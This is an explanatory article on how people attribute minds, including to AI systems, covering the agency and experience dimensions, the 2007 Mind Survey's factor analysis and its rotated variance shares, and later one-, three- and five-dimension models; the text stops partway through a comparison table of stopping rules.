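# Perceived agency and perceived experience: how people attribute minds to AI

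## What the study of mind perception asks

Mind perception is the judgment of which mental capacities something has, such as the ability to feel pain, remember or make a plan. People make these judgments about one another all day, mostly without noticing, and also about pets, unborn children, companies, gods and machines. Psychologists usually sort the capacities into two groups. Agency covers thinking, planning, self-control and action. Experience covers sensing and feeling, including pain, pleasure, hunger and fear. The pairing comes from an online survey that Gray, Gray and Wegner reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007).

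Judgments about whether someone has a mind can have serious consequences. Waytz, Gray and colleagues recall an 1879 court case in *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, in which Standing Bear, a Native American, sued the United States government for recognition as a person. He had to describe his mind to the court. He said that his hand was not the colour of theirs, but "if I pierce it, I shall feel pain".

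### Why observers have to infer minds

When a man reaches for his pen, an onlooker sees an arm extend and fingers close. Theriault and Young use this example in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology* to show how much the onlooker adds. The onlooker infers that the man wanted the pen, probably to write something down, though the desire isn't visible and there may be no paper in sight. By contrast, people usually know their own thoughts without working them out from evidence.

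Philosophers call this puzzle the problem of other minds. Two of the replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* matter most here. In John Stuart Mill's version of the argument from analogy, other people have bodies like mine and act as I do, and I know that in my own case feelings link the body to the act, so other people probably have feelings too. In the argument from best explanation, we infer other minds roughly as physicists infer electrons, because something unseen best explains what we can see.

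Both arguments get shakier with machines. A chatbot has no body like Mill's, only some of the outward signs, and its engineers can offer a rival explanation of those signs in terms of training and computation. Whether that explanation leaves any room for a mind is exactly the point in dispute. (Some philosophers reject the whole set-up and hold that we perceive another person's mind directly, much as we perceive objects. Psychologists can stay out of that quarrel, because they measure the judgment however the observer arrives at it.)

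Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, conclude that because we can't access other minds directly, their existence "is a matter of perception". Taken literally, this is too strong. If nobody can check whether a patient in a vegetative state feels pain, it doesn't follow that the pain depends on what other people believe. But people's beliefs about minds do depend on perception, and that is enough to help the three psychologists explain moral judgment, because people blame and pity according to the minds they think are there.

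### Having a mind and seeming to have one

*AI models as consciousness attributors* (Kang and Kim, 2026) distinguishes two easily confused questions: the ontological question of whether a system is conscious, and the attributional question of whether, and on what basis, people say it is. The answers can differ because the cues that sway people may be unrelated to whatever would make a system conscious. Giving a chatbot a warmer voice, for example, could lead users to see more feeling in it even if nothing else about the system changed. If a thousand people rated that chatbot 80 out of 100 for its capacity to feel pain, the ratings would show how those people perceive the chatbot, but not whether it can feel pain.

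Turing (1950) argued in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that if common usage fixed the meaning of "think", a Gallup poll could answer whether machines think, which he dismissed as absurd. He proposed a game instead. An interrogator trades typed messages with two hidden players, one of them a machine trying to pass for human, and has to work out which is which. The game makes an observer's verdict the test, and psychologists of mind perception took up this part of the paper. In a sense they run the poll Turing rejected, which is reasonable as long as the question is what people think about machines.

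Dennett put the observer at the centre in another way. The example in Dennett (1971), *Intentional Systems*, is a chess computer too complex for its opponent to predict from the wiring or the program. The opponent's best hope is to ask what a rational player who wanted to win, and who knew the position, would do next. Dennett calls anything that people predict like this an intentional system, and it is one only in relation to somebody doing the predicting. The definition leaves open whether the computer really has beliefs. (Dennett later went further and argued that anything this strategy predicts reliably and in rich detail is a believer in the fullest sense, which for belief, at least, brings the two questions close together.)

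Theriault and Young point out that the chess example leaves out moral concern. A player may attribute aims and strategies to the computer and still have no qualms about taking it apart to build a toaster. People can treat something as a planner without feeling moral concern for it, which is one reason to measure perceived feeling separately.

Another question is whether people mean what they say when they attribute minds to AI. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, distinguishes ironic attributions, like those readers make to characters in a novel, from unironic ones, which people would stand by on reflection. Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the language model LaMDA was conscious, sought legal representation for it, which few people would do unless they were sincere. Most cases are less clear. A rating of 30 out of 100 might reflect a weak belief,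 a half-joke or indifference, and researchers can't tell which from the number alone.

### Agency, experience and their moral counterparts

A hungry baby is an everyday example of perceived experience. People assume that it feels hunger and pain, but not that it makes plans. They perceive agency in a chess program because it appears to look ahead, set traps and guard its king, but those who lose to it rarely wonder whether it enjoyed winning.

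Perceived agency and perceived experience each have a moral counterpart. Observers attribute moral agency to something when they see it as able to do right or wrong, and so as open to blame or praise. When a company dumps waste in a river, the people downstream blame the company as well as any manager they could name. Observers attribute moral patiency to something when they think others can wrong it or treat it rightly. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, whereas kicking a parked car wrongs the car's owner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* uses the same idea to define moral status, saying that an animal's suffering matters for the animal's own sake, whatever the consequences for anyone else.

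In *Moral Typecasting*, Gray and Wegner (2009) trace the distinction between moral agents and moral patients back to the time of Aristotle. They illustrate it with theft, which needs both a thief and a victim. Without a thief the missing object is merely lost, and without a victim the taker has merely acquired something. Their moral typecasting hypothesis is that seeing something as a moral agent makes people less ready to see it as a moral patient, and the reverse.

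"Agency" and "moral agency" are separate measures, although the names suggest that the second is a subtype of the first. "Agency" on its own always has the mental sense here, and a chess program can have plenty of it without anyone considering its moves immoral. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, measured all four separately with two questions each, paraphrased below.

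| Measure | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | How far can it make plans and work towards goals? | How far can it exercise self-control? |
| Experience | How far can it experience physical or emotional pain? | How far can it experience physical or emotional pleasure? |
| Moral agency | How wrong would it be for it to harm a person? | How far would it deserve moral responsibility for a bad outcome? |
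| Moral patiency | How wrong would it be for someone to harm it? | How far does it deserve moral concern? |

Researchers need to measure perceived agency separately from blame because they want to know whether perceived agency leads to blame. If they measured agency by asking about blame, they would inevitably find that it does.

Another term, sentience, appears mostly in opinion surveys. It means the capacity to have positive and negative feelings, which is close to what laboratory studies call experience.

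### How a rating study works

Participants in mind perception studies rate the mental abilities, called capacities, of a person, animal, machine or thing, called the target. Ladak and colleagues used 26 targets, including a rock, an ant, a corporation, an adult human and 14 AI systems. Each participant saw 13 of these in random order, each with a name, a picture and a two-sentence description, and answered every question on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal"). The researchers averaged the two answers for each measure. The rock and the ant are included for comparison, because a score of 20 for a robot means very little without the rock's score.

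In any study of this kind, ratings can depend on how the AI systems are described. Participants read that Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, can "negotiate, cooperate, and use deceptive strategies". Those who had never heard of Cicero were to some extent basing their ratings on that description.

If targets with high scores for experience also tend to get high scores for moral concern, the two scores are positively correlated. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1, where 1 means that the two ratings rise and fall together in a perfect linear relationship, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls in a perfect linear relationship as the other rises. We can't tell from a correlation alone what causes what. People may care about a thing because they see feeling in it, they may see feeling in it because they are already fond of it, or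 something else, such as a furry face, may cause both.

To identify causes, researchers change one detail and keep the rest the same, often in a short story called a vignette. In one of Gray and Wegner's vignettes, Sam pushes a tray of glasses off a table and a shard cuts Roger's leg. Accompanying pictures showed each of them as either 5 or 25 years old. Participants rated on seven-point scales how responsible Sam was, how intentional his behaviour was and how much pain Roger felt. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign each participant a version of the story at random. The groups then differ only by chance in everything else, so a reliable difference in their answers suggests that the changed detail caused it. It can still be unclear why the detail matters, since a five-year-old is younger than an adult but also smaller and more appealing.

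### Factor analysis

Researchers often ask people to rate a dozen or more capacities, and many of the ratings are correlated. Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that summarises such ratings with a few underlying dimensions. The term here includes principal component analysis. A toy example with invented ratings from 0 to 10 shows how this works.

| Target | Pain | Hunger | Planning | Memory |
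|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Baby | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Chess program | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Rock | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Across the four targets, pain correlates strongly with hunger (0.98), and planning with memory. Pain correlates only weakly with planning (0.22) and not at all with memory (0). Two dimensions are therefore enough to account for all the differences in the table. A capacity's loading is its correlation with a dimension. Pain loads 0.99 on the first dimension and 0.11 on the second, while planning loads 0.11 on the first and 0.99 on the second. The calculation doesn't name the dimensions. A researcher names them "experience" and "agency" after seeing that pain and hunger load mainly on the first, and planning and memory on the second.

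The number of dimensions depends partly on which targets are rated. Without the baby and the chess program, all four capacities in the table rise and fall together, so a single dimension, something like "amount of mind", would be enough. The position of the axes is also partly a choice. The same four targets fit equally well on one axis from rock to adult, for how much mind a thing has overall, and another from chess program to baby, for doing versus feeling. Gray and Wegner describe this 45-degree rotation. They add that dimensions at right angles in a factor analysis are separable, which is a weaker claim than saying that observers judge one without regard to the other.

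### Effect sizes

With enough participants, even a trivial difference between two targets becomes statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Researchers therefore also report the size of the difference. A common measure is *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of individual ratings from their average. If a robot dog averages 60 for some capacity, a vacuum cleaner averages 50 and the standard deviation is 20, *d* is 10/20, or 0.5. For bell-shaped ratings, about 70% of the dog's scores would be above the vacuum cleaner's average, but the two sets of scores would still overlap a great deal.

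Ladak and colleagues call a *d* of 0.8 or more large, one from 0.5 up to 0.8 medium, and a lower but statistically significant one small. These labels describe the size of the gap relative to the spread of ratings, not where the gap lies on the scale. If two things average 5 and 9 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5, *d* is 0.8 and the difference counts as large, even though people see almost no mind in either.

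## How the 2007 Mind Survey found two dimensions

Before 2007, psychologists generally assumed that things have more or less mind on a single scale, from a stone up to an adult human. *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, published in *Science*, proposed two scales instead. Gray and colleagues collected judgments about 18 capacities, without asking about agency or experience directly, and found those two dimensions through a factor analysis of the answers. The study is still the usual starting point for work on how people perceive machines. Many readers have misunderstood one of its best-known figures, that experience accounts for 88% of the variation, and the study's tables show why.

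### The survey

Visitors to a public website read short descriptions of 13 characters and then chose one of 24 surveys. Eighteen of the surveys each covered one mental capacity, such as hunger, memory or self-control. The other six covered personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. Seven of the characters were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The rest were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a woman who had recently died, God, and a robot called Kismet.

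*Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reproduces the descriptions that respondents read. In its description, Kismet perceives social signals by sight and sound and sends back "his own signals" through gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling. The description doesn't mention plans or feelings, so respondents had to infer these from two sentences and a photograph.

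Thirteen characters make 78 pairs, and every survey included all of them. In the pain survey, for example, a respondent might see the girl and the chimpanzee side by side on the screen and say which was more capable of "experiencing physical or emotional pain". The five possible answers ran from "Much more this one" on the left, through "Both equally", to "Much more this one" on the right. Anyone who chose the pain survey answered 78 questions, all about pain.

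People started about 3,400 surveys and finished 2,399, an average of 100 for each of the 24 different surveys. Some people took more than one, so there were 2,040 respondents. Most came through links on psychology websites. Their average age was 30, and 64% were female, 78% white and 70% Christian. The large share of Christians may have affected how the sample rated God.

### From comparisons to dimensions

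The completed surveys contain about 187,000 comparisons, but the factor analysis used only 234 averages, one for each of 13 characters on each of 18 capacities. Gray and colleagues calculated each average from a character's ratings in its 12 pairings, across everyone who took the survey on that capacity. They then correlated the capacities across the characters. For example, they correlated hunger with fear by comparing the 13 hunger averages with the 13 fear averages.

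Next they ran a principal component analysis on the correlations, kept two components and applied a varimax rotation. This turns the axes, keeping them at right angles, so that each capacity loads heavily on one axis and lightly on the other, as far as the data allow. The dimensions are then easier to name. Half of the published loadings are below.

| Capacity | Loading on experience | Loading on agency |
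|---|---|---|
| Hunger | .97 | .15 |
| Fear | .93 | .31 |
| Pain | .89 | .41 |
| Consciousness | .71 | .69 |
| Joy | .67 | .60 |
| Thought | .68 | .73 |
| Planning | .55 | .82 |
| Memory | .33 | .91 |
| Self-control | .18 | .97 |

Hunger is the clearest marker of experience, and self-control is the clearest marker of agency. Gray and colleagues assigned each capacity to the dimension on which it loaded more heavily, which gave experience 11 capacities and agency seven. Some capacities loaded almost equally on both. Consciousness, which the survey defined as "having experiences and being aware of things", loaded more heavily on experience by only .02, and thought loaded more heavily on agency by .05. So the study gives little support for treating perceived consciousness as a matter of experience alone.

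Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, points out that many capacities load almost equally on both dimensions. He also finds the agency group varied, since memory, morality and recognising emotions are less obviously about acting than planning is. A factor analysis can only group the capacities researchers include, and the survey's 18 include nothing about seeing or hearing, although its description of Kismet mentions both.

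The loadings also show how closely the two groups of capacities are related. Because the two dimensions are uncorrelated, multiplying two capacities' loadings on each dimension and adding the products gives roughly the correlation between them. For hunger and self-control the result is .32 (.97 × .18 + .15 × .97), and for pain and planning it is .83. Characters that ranked high for pain mostly ranked high for planning too, so the two groups do not separate as neatly as they would in a textbook example of factor analysis.

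### Where the characters landed

Gray and colleagues scored each character on both dimensions and rescaled the scores to plot them from 0 to 1. Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?* describes most of the plot. Respondents put themselves and other normal adults highest on both dimensions, and the dead woman at the bottom of both. The baby scored high on experience and low on agency, and God was the reverse. The fetus and the man in a vegetative state scored low on agency and somewhere in the middle on experience.

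*Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) summarizes the result for the robot Kismet as very little experience and a middling amount of agency. This put Kismet on the same low-experience side of the plot as God, but with much less agency. Kismet was the only machine in the 2007 survey, while later studies of chatbots and self-driving cars use many more.

The scores are relative, although a plot that starts at 0 can make them look absolute. Respondents judged whether Kismet could feel more or less pain than a frog, a baby or a dead woman, not how much pain it could feel. If everyone had thought that Kismet felt a little pain and all the others felt more, it would still have come last. The rankings therefore don't show whether people thought the robot could feel anything at all.

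Some of the placements also varied between groups of respondents. Gray and colleagues divided respondents in nine ways, including by age, religious belief and politics, and compared the scores of all 13 characters on both dimensions. Of these 234 comparisons, 23 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 12. People who believed more strongly in an afterlife saw more agency in God and less in the dog, the chimpanzee and most of the living humans. Republicans saw less agency in Kismet than Democrats did. With so many comparisons, any one of these differences, including the one about Kismet, could easily be a fluke.

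Harvard University's account also calls the two dimensions independent, but varimax rotation makes the scores uncorrelated whatever the respondents think. The survey did find that some characters scored much higher on one dimension than on the other.

### Where the 88% comes from

A principal component analysis first scales each capacity to have a variance of one, so the 18 capacities have a total variance of 18. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of that variance it accounts for. Gray and colleagues report eigenvalues of 15.85 and 1.46, which are 88% and 8% of the total. They attribute the first share to experience and the second to agency.

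The published loadings don't fit that description. The square of a loading is the share of a capacity's variance that a dimension accounts for. Experience therefore accounts for 94% of the variance in hunger (.97²) but only 3% of the variance in self-control (.18²). Across all 18 capacities, the squared loadings add up to 8.7 for experience and 8.6 for agency. Gray and colleagues don't report these sums, which are calculated from the table in the supplement.

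| | First component | Second component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rotation | 15.85 units (88%) | 1.46 units (8%) | 17.3 units |
| After rotation | Experience: 8.7 units (48%) | Agency: 8.6 units (48%) | 17.3 units |

The totals agree because rotation changes each component's share of the variance but not the sum. *Rotating the Principal Components* (2023), a set of University of Toronto lecture slides, proves this, along with the rule that each component's squared loadings add up to its eigenvalue before rotation.

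One can check this by rotating the published loadings back by 45 degrees. A capacity's loading on the first new axis is the sum of its two published loadings divided by √2, and its loading on the second is their difference divided by √2. The squared loadings on each new axis sum to 15.83 and 1.46, which match the reported eigenvalues to within rounding. On the first axis, hunger loads .79, self-control .81 and consciousness .99, and none of the 18 capacities loads below .79. On the second, hunger loads .58, self-control −.56 and consciousness almost zero. These are the same kind of axes as in the earlier toy example, one for overall mind and one for doing versus feeling.

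The 88% therefore belongs to a general "amount of mind" component, which is no longer a separate dimension after the axes are rotated. Experience and agency, as the paper names and plots them, explain nearly equal shares of the variance.

The mix-up has affected later papers. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, cite the 2007 results when they write that experience often accounts for more variance than agency, although they also mention an unpublished replication that apparently disagreed. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2016), in *Varieties of experience*, note that experience accounted for nearly all of the variance, and use this to question whether the data could have supported more than one dimension. When the same three psychologists repeated the survey for their 2017 paper, their rotated dimensions accounted for 42% (agency) and 39% (experience) of the variance,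 and they remarked on the contrast with the original's 88% (experience) and 8% (agency). But the original's figures were from before rotation. After rotation they were 48% and 48%, so the 2017 result was mostly a successful replication.

Leaving out the rotation can also change where machines appear. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, asked 500 people in Japan about the same 18 capacities in seven targets. The squared loadings for their first component add up to its eigenvalue, 11.4, which suggests that they didn't rotate. They call this component experience, but planning and thought also load on it, at .65 and .78. Their second component, which they call agency, runs from hunger at −.57 to planning at .59, so a target can score high on it because people think it can plan or because they think it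 can't feel hunger.

A robot and a supercomputer both scored above an adult human on that second component. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that Japanese people may attribute more agency to machines than Westerners do. That may be true, but machines could score above humans in any country, because not feeling hunger, fear or pain raises the score on this component.

Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, also found a general component, which explained 80 to 85% of the variance. They took this as evidence for a single dimension of mind, which is one of several rivals to the 2007 model.

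### Punishment and reluctance to harm

Gray and colleagues averaged the six personal judgments for each character, as they had the capacity ratings, and correlated the averages with the agency and experience scores. Four of the judgments correlated positively with both dimensions, with correlations from .38 to .72: liking a character, wanting to save it from destruction, wanting to make it happy, and thinking that it has a soul. Characters perceived as having more agency or experience were generally valued more.

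The other two judgments followed different patterns. In one survey, respondents imagined that both characters had caused a person's death and said which deserved more punishment. In another, they said which character they would find it more painful to harm.

| Judgment | Correlation with agency | Correlation with experience |
|---|---|---|
| Deserves punishment | .82 | .22 |
| Painful to harm | .26 | .85 |

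Agency accounts for 67% of the variation in deserved punishment and experience for 5%, based on the squared correlations. For reluctance to harm, agency accounts for 7% and experience for 72%. Gray and colleagues concluded that people link agency with moral agency and hence responsibility, and experience with moral patiency and hence rights. Most later research on blaming machines and on sparing them harm builds on these two links.

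The link between agency and punishment is partly circular, because one of the seven agency capacities is morality, which the survey defined as "telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing". People are obviously likely to be more lenient toward a character that can't tell right from wrong. Dropping morality from the list wouldn't help much, because the loadings imply that it correlated at about .97 with self-control among these characters. With the two so hard to separate, the data are no basis for predicting how people would judge a machine that plans brilliantly but has no moral sense.

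The harm question asks how painful it would be for the respondent to cause the harm, which is not quite the same as how wrong it would be. An owner might find it agonising to hurt a dog because of what the dog feels, or because the dog is family. The survey's description of its dog, a spaniel named Charlie, calls him a "beloved member" of his family, which may have made respondents more reluctant to harm him. The survey also didn't test whether people who would find it painful to harm a character believe that the character has rights.

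### What thirteen characters can support

The 2,399 completed surveys make the study look larger than it was for a factor analysis. A typical average used about 100 surveys, so Gray and colleagues could be fairly confident of where their respondents ranked the baby for hunger. But every correlation in the paper, whether between two capacities or between a dimension and a moral judgment, uses only 13 data points, one for each character. More respondents would have made those points more precise but would not have added any.

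With only 13 characters, the estimates of the moral correlations are imprecise. If the characters were a random sample of everything that might have a mind, the 95% confidence interval would run from about .49 to .94 for the .82 correlation between agency and punishment, and from about −.38 to .69 for the .22 correlation between experience and punishment. At that sample size, a correlation has to reach about .55 to be statistically significant, and the weakest correlations for liking, saving, happiness and soul fall below that. Gray and colleagues directly tested the differences between the agency and experience correlations for punishment and for harm, and both were significant. But they chose the characters by hand, and there is no formula for how well a hand-picked set represents everything else that might have a mind.

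Whether the second dimension counts as more than noise depends on the test used. Gray and colleagues used the common rule of keeping components with eigenvalues above 1, and the second component's eigenvalue was 1.46. Malle prefers a stricter method called parallel analysis, in which the researcher shuffles the data many times and keeps only components larger than those the shuffled data produce. By that standard 1.46 is too small. Thirteen data points can support at most 12 components, so in shuffled data the 18 units of variance would average 1.5 per component, and the second largest component would be above that average.

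But that comparison is especially strict when the first component is as large as 15.85. Only 2.15 units remained for all the other components, and the second accounted for two-thirds of that. A replication by Weisman and colleagues, with 248 new participants and between 10 and 17 for each capacity, also produced very similar dimensions. Four of the 18 capacities (pride, embarrassment, personality and rage) moved from one dimension to the other, but all four had sizeable loadings on both dimensions in the original survey. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to who happened to visit the original survey's website.

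Weisman and colleagues used the same 13 characters, however, so their replication can't show whether a different set would have given the same result. God and Kismet are the main examples of agency with little experience, and the result might have been different without them. Respondents may well think about God in ways that don't apply to anything else. Kismet was the only robot and had only one description, so the 2007 data can't show whether a second robot, or a chess program, would have received similar ratings.

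Weisman and colleagues raise another limit, which adding more characters would not remove. Each respondent considered only one capacity, so nobody had to think about hunger and fear together. The correlation between the two means that the characters one group ranked high for hunger were the ones another group ranked high for fear. This is good evidence about how people compare characters, but much weaker evidence that anyone regards hunger and fear as parts of the same thing. Weisman and colleagues designed their own studies to test that directly.

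## Whether there are one, two, three or more dimensions

Since 2007, psychologists have found one, two, three and occasionally five dimensions of perceived mind. Much of the disagreement comes from how they collected and analysed the ratings. This matters particularly for machines, because people who deny that a robot can feel hunger or pain may readily agree that it can see and hear, and the number of dimensions determines whether those two judgments are combined in one score.

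### Body, heart and mind

Each respondent to the 2007 survey compared many characters on one capacity. In their 2017 paper, Weisman and colleagues instead asked each person about 40 capacities, usually for a single target. They began with a robot and a beetle because they expected people to disagree about both. Ratings can only be correlated if they vary, and nearly everyone thinks, for example, that an adult can feel joy. In the first study, 205 people rated the robot and 200 rated the beetle, from 0 ("Not at all capable") to 6 ("Highly capable"), based only on a photograph and a label.

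The researchers repeated this study with 406 new people. In a third study, 400 people rated the robot and the beetle side by side, and in a fourth, 431 people each rated one of 21 targets, from a stapler to an adult human. All four studies found the same three factors, called body, heart and mind. After rotation, body accounted for 36–40% of the variance, heart for 26–31% and mind for 16–20%. The loadings below come from the first study.

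| Capacity | Dimension in 2007 | Body | Heart | Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting hungry | Experience | .92 | −.01 | −.06 |
| Experiencing pain | Experience | .92 | .09 | .02 |
| Experiencing pride | Experience | .29 | .84 | .05 |
| Telling right from wrong | Agency | −.04 | .62 | .31 |
| Exercising self-restraint | Agency | .24 | .57 | .30 |
| Remembering things | Agency | −.20 | .18 | .71 |
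| Working toward a goal | Agency | .09 | .17 | .62 |
| Seeing things | Not included | .35 | −.08 | .63 |

These factors split both of the 2007 dimensions. Hunger and pride now fall on different factors, as do self-restraint and memory. The heart factor combines social emotions with moral abilities, and the mind factor combines perception with memory and the pursuit of goals. Unexpectedly, free will loaded mainly on body (.71) and holding beliefs on heart (.77). Weisman and colleagues suspect that people took "free will" to mean moving about without being pushed, and "beliefs" to mean moral or personal convictions.

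The longer list of capacities could have produced the third factor on its own, since the 2007 list had nothing about seeing or hearing. To check, Weisman and colleagues used their 40 capacities in the 2007 procedure, with 549 people and the original 13 characters. This again gave two dimensions that roughly resembled agency and experience, accounting for 34% and 29% of the variance. The fit was looser than before because guilt, embarrassment and seeing loaded more heavily on agency. Body, heart and mind didn't appear, so the longer list can't be the whole explanation.

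### Affect, moral and mental regulation, and reality interaction

Malle also found three dimensions, but grouped the capacities differently. In the first of several studies, 148 students each rated one of 16 targets, including "the most advanced robot in 2050", on 28 capacities. Malle called the dimensions affect (hunger, pain, anger and joy), moral and mental regulation (having values, feeling shame, deliberating and choosing) and reality interaction (perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating). The same three dimensions appeared when 415 people rated an adult, a two-year-old, a cat or a home-care robot on 54 capacities.

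In this version, experience stays mostly the same but is called affect, while agency splits into two dimensions that are still related. When Malle allowed the dimensions to correlate, moral and mental regulation correlated with reality interaction at between .30 and .48, depending on the study. So people who thought a target could perceive and remember also tended, moderately, to think it could deliberate and follow values.

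Malle matches these three dimensions one to one with body, heart and mind, but objects to the labels. Almost half of the capacities that loaded heavily on "body" are basic emotions, such as fear and calm, and "heart" includes telling right from wrong. The objection seems fair, but Malle's own data have a similar problem. Gratitude and love loaded on affect when people judged what targets could do, but moved toward the moral dimension when people said what they would want a robot to do. Both teams group hunger with pain and memory with perception, but they disagree about where the warmer emotions belong.

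The five-dimensional version comes from asking 159 people which of 42 capacities a home or military robot should have. Their preferences split affect into positive and negative feelings and separated moral from social cognition. This makes sense, since someone might want a care robot to feel gratitude but not stress. When 304 people instead judged what targets could actually do, their answers gave the usual three dimensions.

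Malle turned the results into a 20-item questionnaire that researchers can score on three or five dimensions. HRI Scale Database's *Dimensions of Mind Perception (MMP35)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of scales for research on human–robot interaction, lists the items. The scale groups "planning for the future" with "understanding others' minds" under social cognition, though planning was one of the original markers of agency. According to the entry, Malle reported the scale's reliability but no test of its validity. Malle chose the 20 items partly because each loaded cleanly on one dimension, so the scale's neat structure isn't separate evidence for the theory.

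### One dimension

Tzelios and colleagues thought that earlier studies used too few targets. They had Australian undergraduates rate 40 targets (43 in the last study), including people of different ages, a murderer, a cockroach, a whale, a hurricane, a university and God. Every participant rated every target on every capacity, so the researchers kept the task manageable by asking about only nine capacities in the first study and six in the other three. The samples ranged from 37 to 156 students.

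A single component accounted for 85%, 83%, 82% and 80% of the variance in the four studies. The researchers also applied nine methods of counting dimensions to 500 resampled versions of each dataset. All nine indicated one dimension in two of the studies, and in the other two only a method based on *t*-tests indicated a second. Chairs and rocks scored lowest on the resulting scale, and adult humans scored highest.

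Tzelios and colleagues also varied the order of the questions. Some students rated a target on all the capacities before moving on to the next target, while others rated all the targets on one capacity before moving on to the next. The result was the same either way. This doesn't rule out Weisman and colleagues' explanation for finding three dimensions, because Tzelios and colleagues averaged the ratings over participants before looking for dimensions in both versions.

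### Why the same ratings can give different answers

The invented ratings below show why that matters. Four people rate an adult, a robot and a stapler from 0 to 10. They agree completely about the adult and the stapler, but not about the robot.

| Target | Rater | Joy | Pride | Sight | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | All four | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Robot | Ana | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Robot | Ben | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
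| Robot | Carla | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Robot | Dan | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stapler | All four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher averages over the raters and correlates the capacities across the three targets. For each capacity (joy, pride, sight and memory), the averages are 10, 5 and 0. Every correlation is 1, so there is one dimension, running from stapler to adult.

Now suppose the researcher looks only at the four ratings of the robot. Joy still correlates perfectly with pride, and sight with memory, but joy and sight don't correlate at all. Ben thinks that the robot has feelings but can't see, and Carla thinks the opposite. These ratings have two dimensions, one for feeling and one for perceiving and remembering, and averaging had hidden both.

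A third option is to pool all 12 sets of ratings, one for each pairing of rater and target. Joy and sight then correlate at .85. The first component accounts for 92% of the variance and the second for 8%, so the number of dimensions reported depends on whether the researcher thinks 8% is enough to count as a second.

The first analysis shows how targets differ from one another, and the second shows which capacities people think go together. Capacities can easily correlate across targets even when people don't think they go together. Animals that can see can generally also feel pain, so the two capacities will correlate across almost any list of animals, but someone who learns that a new machine can see has little reason to conclude that it feels pain. But correlations across raters miss anything that people agree on. All four raters are certain that an adult feels joy and can see, so the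 adult's ratings add nothing to the second analysis.

Most of the published studies used either the first method or the third.

| Study | Targets | Capacities | What the researchers correlated | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | 13 | 18 | Averages for each target | 2 |
| Weisman and colleagues, 2007 method | 13 | 40 | Averages for each target | 2 |
| Tzelios and colleagues | 40 or 43 | 6 or 9 | Averages for each target | 1 |
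| Weisman and colleagues, own method | 2 or 21 | 40 | Individual ratings, targets pooled | 3 |
| Malle, judged capacities | 4 or 16 | 28 to 54 | Individual ratings, targets pooled | 3 |

All the studies that averaged ratings across people found one or two dimensions, and those that kept individual ratings found three. This is expected if averaging removes the disagreements between people and leaves mostly the differences between targets.

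Weisman and colleagues describe their method as a more direct way to learn which capacities people think belong together, but that's only partly true, because they pooled the people who rated the robot with those who rated the beetle. On the body factor, hunger loaded at .92 and doing computations loaded at −.73. Presumably few people believe that hunger stops a thing from computing. The negative loading mostly reflects the difference between a robot, which computes but doesn't eat, and a beetle, which eats but doesn't compute, as far as most people know.

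Weisman and colleagues had originally planned to analyse the two targets, a robot and an insect, separately. They later called that plan "fundamentally flawed", because a capacity that nearly everyone denies to robots can't form a factor among people rating robots. When they ran the separate analyses anyway, the most reliable result for each target was a distinction between emotional and perceptual capacities. This is good evidence that people distinguish feeling from perceiving. The evidence that people also separate bodily feelings from emotions depends more on the contrast between the robot and the insect.

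### Capacities, targets and the rule for stopping

The choice of targets affects the size of the general "amount of mind" component. Weisman and colleagues (2016) reported the first factor before rotation, which is the closest equivalent to Tzelios and colleagues' single dimension. It accounted for 46% of the variance when people rated a robot or a beetle, and 63% when they rated one of the 21 targets. A list that runs from a stapler to an adult is bound to produce a large general component, because people think the stapler has no mental capacities and the adult has all of them.

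Of the 43 targets in Tzelios and colleagues' last study, 17 were human and 12 were animals. Only Google and Siri resembled AI systems, and none of the targets was a robot. A second dimension would have been much more likely to emerge if the list had included ten chess programs and ten newborn animals.

Asking about only a few capacities also makes a second dimension harder to find. One of the nine methods, called the broken stick, treats the total variance as a stick snapped at random into as many pieces as there are capacities. A component counts only if its share of the variance is larger than the average piece of the same rank. With six pieces, the second longest averages 24% of the stick. But in the six-capacity studies, all the components after the first made up at most 20% of the variance combined, so this method could not have detected a second dimension. The same is true of the study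 with nine capacities, where a second component would have needed 20% and only 15% was left.

The results also contradict the 2007 survey less than the paper's title suggests. Before rotation, the general component in the 2007 data was even larger, explaining 88% of the variance. Gray and colleagues kept a second component and Tzelios and colleagues didn't, so they disagree mainly about whether the remaining variance justifies a second dimension.

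Malle's paper shows that the number of dimensions researchers find depends heavily on their stopping rule, which determines how many components they keep. Malle compared parallel analysis with two older rules: the eigenvalue rule that Gray and colleagues used, and the scree test, in which researchers plot the components by size and keep those above the point where the curve flattens.

| Question and number of capacities | People | Older rules | Parallel analysis | Malle's choice |
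|---|---|---|---|---|
| What targets can do, 28 | 148 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
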